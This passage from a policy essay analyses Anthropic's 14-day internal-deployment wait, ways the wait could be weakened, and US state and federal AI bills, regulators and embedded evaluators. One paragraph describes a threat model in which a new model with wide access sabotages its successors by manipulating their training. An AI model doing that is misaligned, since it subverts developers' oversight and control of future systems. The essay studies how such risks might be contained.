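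Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, raised a concern close to the erosion view. The concern is that without a threshold that a model either crosses or doesn't, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Such a threshold gives everyone a moment to stop and look.

In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement accusing Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the dropped promise. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Their agreement shows how widely people distrusted the company, but it isn't evidence for any particular replacement for the promise.

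The critics concede a good deal. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to drop it, but he also thinks the company should answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz wrote that he had more hope for a company taking a stand when the need arises than for one promising to do so later, and the delays of autumn 2026 support his view so far.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are talking about different parts of a gate. Tests and safeguards have to change as people learn more, but a promise constrains a company only if the company can't loosen it when it becomes difficult to keep. A rule could satisfy both sides if it let a company relax a gate only for models whose training begins at least six months after the company announces the change. Under that rule, Anthropic's change to its security standard eight days before the release of Claude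 Opus 4 would not have applied to that model. However, a company could also repeal this rule.

### Those who want a law

Garrison Lovely, a journalist whom Mowshowitz quotes, says self-regulation "is and has always been a farce". Williams and Freund reach a milder conclusion from Anthropic's own reasoning. They argue that if one company can't sustain safeguards that its rivals lack, it should campaign harder for rules that bind them all.

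By November, Amodei was asking Congress for such rules. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, lists five:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally
- tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block both release and internal training
- outside evaluators inside each company
- a waiting period before a new model helps to improve the next one
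- thresholds that block models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities

Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research. CyberScoop reports that he prefers to block unsafe models because that gives companies a reason to develop safer technology.

A company can adjust what it says it wants from the law until a legislature votes. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had sent to a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected to both the bill's terms and the decision to circulate it. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft left out some things the company wants, partly because the ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language.

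The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks even a strict American law would fall short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. The group wants an immediate pause and an international agreement. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

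### A wait of 14 days, or of 90

Anthropic's newest gate is a 14-day waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it during that time for research meant to make future models more capable, though staff may still use it for safety and security work. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between the two figures as a sign of competitive pressure. That is probably right, although the figures are compatible, since a wait hurts a company less when its rivals must wait too.

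A fixed wait avoids the problem that undid Anthropic's later thresholds. Nobody has to decide whether an ambiguous test result makes a model dangerous, and nobody can argue on day 9 that the wait is over. But unless another rule stops them, researchers may start using the model on day 15 whatever the tests have found.

The company sacrifices less than the full waiting time, because its research continues with the previous model. If a new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days sets the company back by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. The table applies this formula to two invented speed-ups. Its last column is based on the earlier assumption that testers need 60 days on average to find a hidden dangerous capability.

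| Length of wait | Setback if the model makes research 20% faster | Setback if it makes research twice as fast | Chance that testers find the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 days | 7 days | 21% |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days | 63% |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days | 78% |

If automation made testing ten times as fast, the chance of finding the capability in 14 days would rise to about 90%. So whether two weeks is enough depends on how well automated tests work and what they are meant to detect. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) points out that some faults are hard to find quickly, such as those that appear only when many agents work together or a task runs for a long time. Her proposed wait would start at 10 days and could grow to 90.

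The best use of that time would be to check whether the new model might sabotage its successors. Anthropic's policy already treats this as a separate danger, because a model with wide access could manipulate how the company trains the next one. Checking first matters more than with an ordinary product, since the successor might inherit the fault.

The wait would do little to slow AI development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might accelerate, in which a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are much shorter than the "even an extra year or two" that Amodei hoped in September pacing might provide. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes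 that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and the critical level of ability, in which case 14-day waits would add up to at most 84 days.

The formula also gives a reason to worry about how long the waiting requirement will survive. The setback grows as each new model speeds up research more, so the wait slows the process most when it is accelerating fastest, as a brake should. But the company's incentive to escape the wait grows at the same rate, as it did with the promise to pause.

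### How the wait could lose its content

Anthropic can shorten or end the wait on its own authority. Amodei calls it an experiment, and *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said it might grow longer. Treating the wait as an experiment is reasonable for an untested rule, but Anthropic hasn't published what result would lead it to lengthen or drop the wait.

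Several phrases could let a company weaken the rule without breaking its wording. The wait starts "after training", but a model produces usable intermediate versions, called checkpoints, long before training ends, and staff might use one of those for research. The wait covers a model that "advances the frontier", so a company could release a series of small upgrades and decide that none of them qualifies. Safety work is exempt, but a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. And if staff would have spent ten days setting up and testing a new model anyway, a 14-day wait adds only four days.

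annawang's version closes some of these gaps. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, and the wait would start on that date. A whole family of models would come under the rule once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Small upgrades would therefore count together. The MD-80's greasing interval had no such fixed point.

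Her proposal would also let the auditor release one named checkpoint early in an emergency to respond to a specific incident, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the decision. The U.S. Air Force's two-person rule had a similarly narrow exception. A hash can't show that nobody used the model during the wait, so the auditor would also need records of who ran it and for what.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, suggests a simpler check, under which a company could use a model to build its successor only after the public had been using that model for at least 90 days. Anyone can look up a release date, and millions of users would find faults that testers miss. However, Anthropic was holding back new models in November because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough. Under Patel's rule, every extra week spent improving the classifiers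 would also delay its research, which would give the company a reason to release too soon.

### State laws and federal bills

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer may change its framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

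The law thus requires a company to keep its current promises but does not specify what they must be. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties. The part of the law that requires a company to follow its framework may therefore not cover a promise that appears only in an essay, such as the 14-day wait.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern, and its duties are due to start in January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Both states require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes, but neither requires a company to wait before releasing a model.

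Three proposals in Congress would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

| Law or proposal | What binds the developer | Who enforces it | How it could loosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publishing a framework and following it | California's attorney general | The company revises its framework, or the legislature amends the law |
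| RAISE Act | Much the same, from January 2027 | New York's attorney general, with a new oversight office | As in California |
| FRONTIER Act | Orders blocking dangerous models, but no federal safety standards | New federal regulator | The regulator blocks fewer models |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before releasing an advanced model | New federal regulator | The regulator approves more easily |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators, liability for models' unintended acts, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | New federal regulator and the courts | The regulator sets loose limits or none |

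Under the MONITOR Act, an advanced model stays unreleased until someone approves it, much as an interlocked machine stays off until the guard closes, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets a model go on sale unless someone acts to stop it. An understaffed regulator would therefore delay releases under the MONITOR Act, but companies would barely notice the understaffing under the FRONTIER Act. Requiring approval before release would not by itself keep a company from using the model internally to build the next one, which is the danger the waiting period addresses.

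A statute is harder to change than a company policy, but officials can weaken it without a vote in Congress, as the SEC has proposed to do with audits of internal controls. A regulator in the Commerce Department would also answer to the president, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress would struggle to protect the regulator's head from dismissal. So officials could adjust a federal gate too, though they wouldn't profit directly from each release. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's would still apply if the federal gate were weakened.

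Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, The Straits Times reports. At that rate, the models would make almost three years of progress at the earlier pace before those measures took effect.

### Evaluators inside the company

A company may be able to end a voluntary wait without anyone outside noticing. Embedded evaluators are meant to prevent this. Those at Anthropic have what Amodei calls "employee-like access", so they could in principle see whether researchers had started using a new model on the third day. Repeated outside inspections halted the decline of quality routines in drug factories, so there is good reason to expect evaluators to help.

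Access is not enough, though, because an evaluator who sees a breach can't make it public if the company must approve publication. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact from its risk reports. Those complaints predate the evaluators, but they show what to look for in the evaluators' contracts, which should say who may end the arrangement and whether evaluators may disclose that the company has withdrawn their access.

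Who pays the evaluator also matters, because a company that pays can choose a lenient one. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* describes Anthropic's own proposals for federal law, which would require at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from choosing a lenient one. This would have helped at Société Générale, where the assistants who checked trades deferred to the traders.

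Amodei's proposal is modeled on bank supervision, where supervisors can be too lenient, as the Bank of England was with Barings. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share the staff's view of what is reasonable. Rotating evaluators would help, but it would also remove people who know the company well.

### Questions to put to any AI gate

The older cases suggest questions that apply to a company's promise, a contract or a statute.

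| Question | Where it comes from | What to look for in an AI gate |
|---|---|---|
| Would an outsider notice if it stopped working? | Nurses' double-checks, where two signatures hid the missing work | Usage records that an independent person reads |
| Who can loosen it, and what do they gain? | The NIH, which funded the research it regulated | Approval by someone who doesn't profit from the release |
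| What does a user gain by getting round it? | Machine guards that slowed the work | Whether that gain grows as models become more dangerous |
| Does it leave a safe way to do necessary work? | Lathes without a set-up mode | Clear exemptions for safety research and emergencies |
| What do people compare each change with? | The MD-80's greasing interval | The original terms, published beside the new ones |
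| Does it carry over to the next product? | The Therac-25, which lacked earlier interlocks | Rules that cover every later model by default |
| Has anyone measured what it catches? | The shoe rule at American airports | Planted faults and published failure rates |
| Who would fight to keep it? | Accounting firms defending audits | Evaluators, insurers or customers who rely on it |

A gate can be strong in one respect and weak in another. Patel's rule would be easy for outsiders to check but would give companies a reason to release models early. SB 53 requires a company to explain its changes publicly, but the company still decides what to change.

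### Where the older cases mislead

The greasing interval grew eightfold over some thirty years, which left time for someone to notice. AI companies have rewritten their gates within months, and they replace a model before it can build up much of a safety record. A numerical requirement also goes out of date faster than the two-key rule for missile launches. Two keys still divide a launch between two officers as they did decades ago, but 14 days of testing may mean much more or much less once AI systems do most of the testing. AI gates therefore need to be revised more often than a missile crew's rule, and each revision is a chance to weaken them.

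There are also few leading AI developers, so a government could place evaluators in every frontier laboratory, whereas German insurers couldn't inspect 133,000 metalworking companies. A handful of companies can also agree on common terms more easily than thousands could. Lotz reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models on the day Amodei announced the wait. But when there are so few companies, one defector changes the position of all the others. Researchers learned what seat-belt interlocks and audit rules achieved by comparing those who had them with those who didn't, and there are too few AI developers to study their safeguards this way.

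The biggest difference is how well people understand the hazard. Engineers know what a press does to a hand, and infection experts knew how the K-12 strain behaved. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a model that helps design its successor. Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risk very small, while Lifland thinks this will take many years and probably an agreement with China. No existing test can settle which of them is right, or whether a wait of 14 days, 90 days or several years would be long enough.
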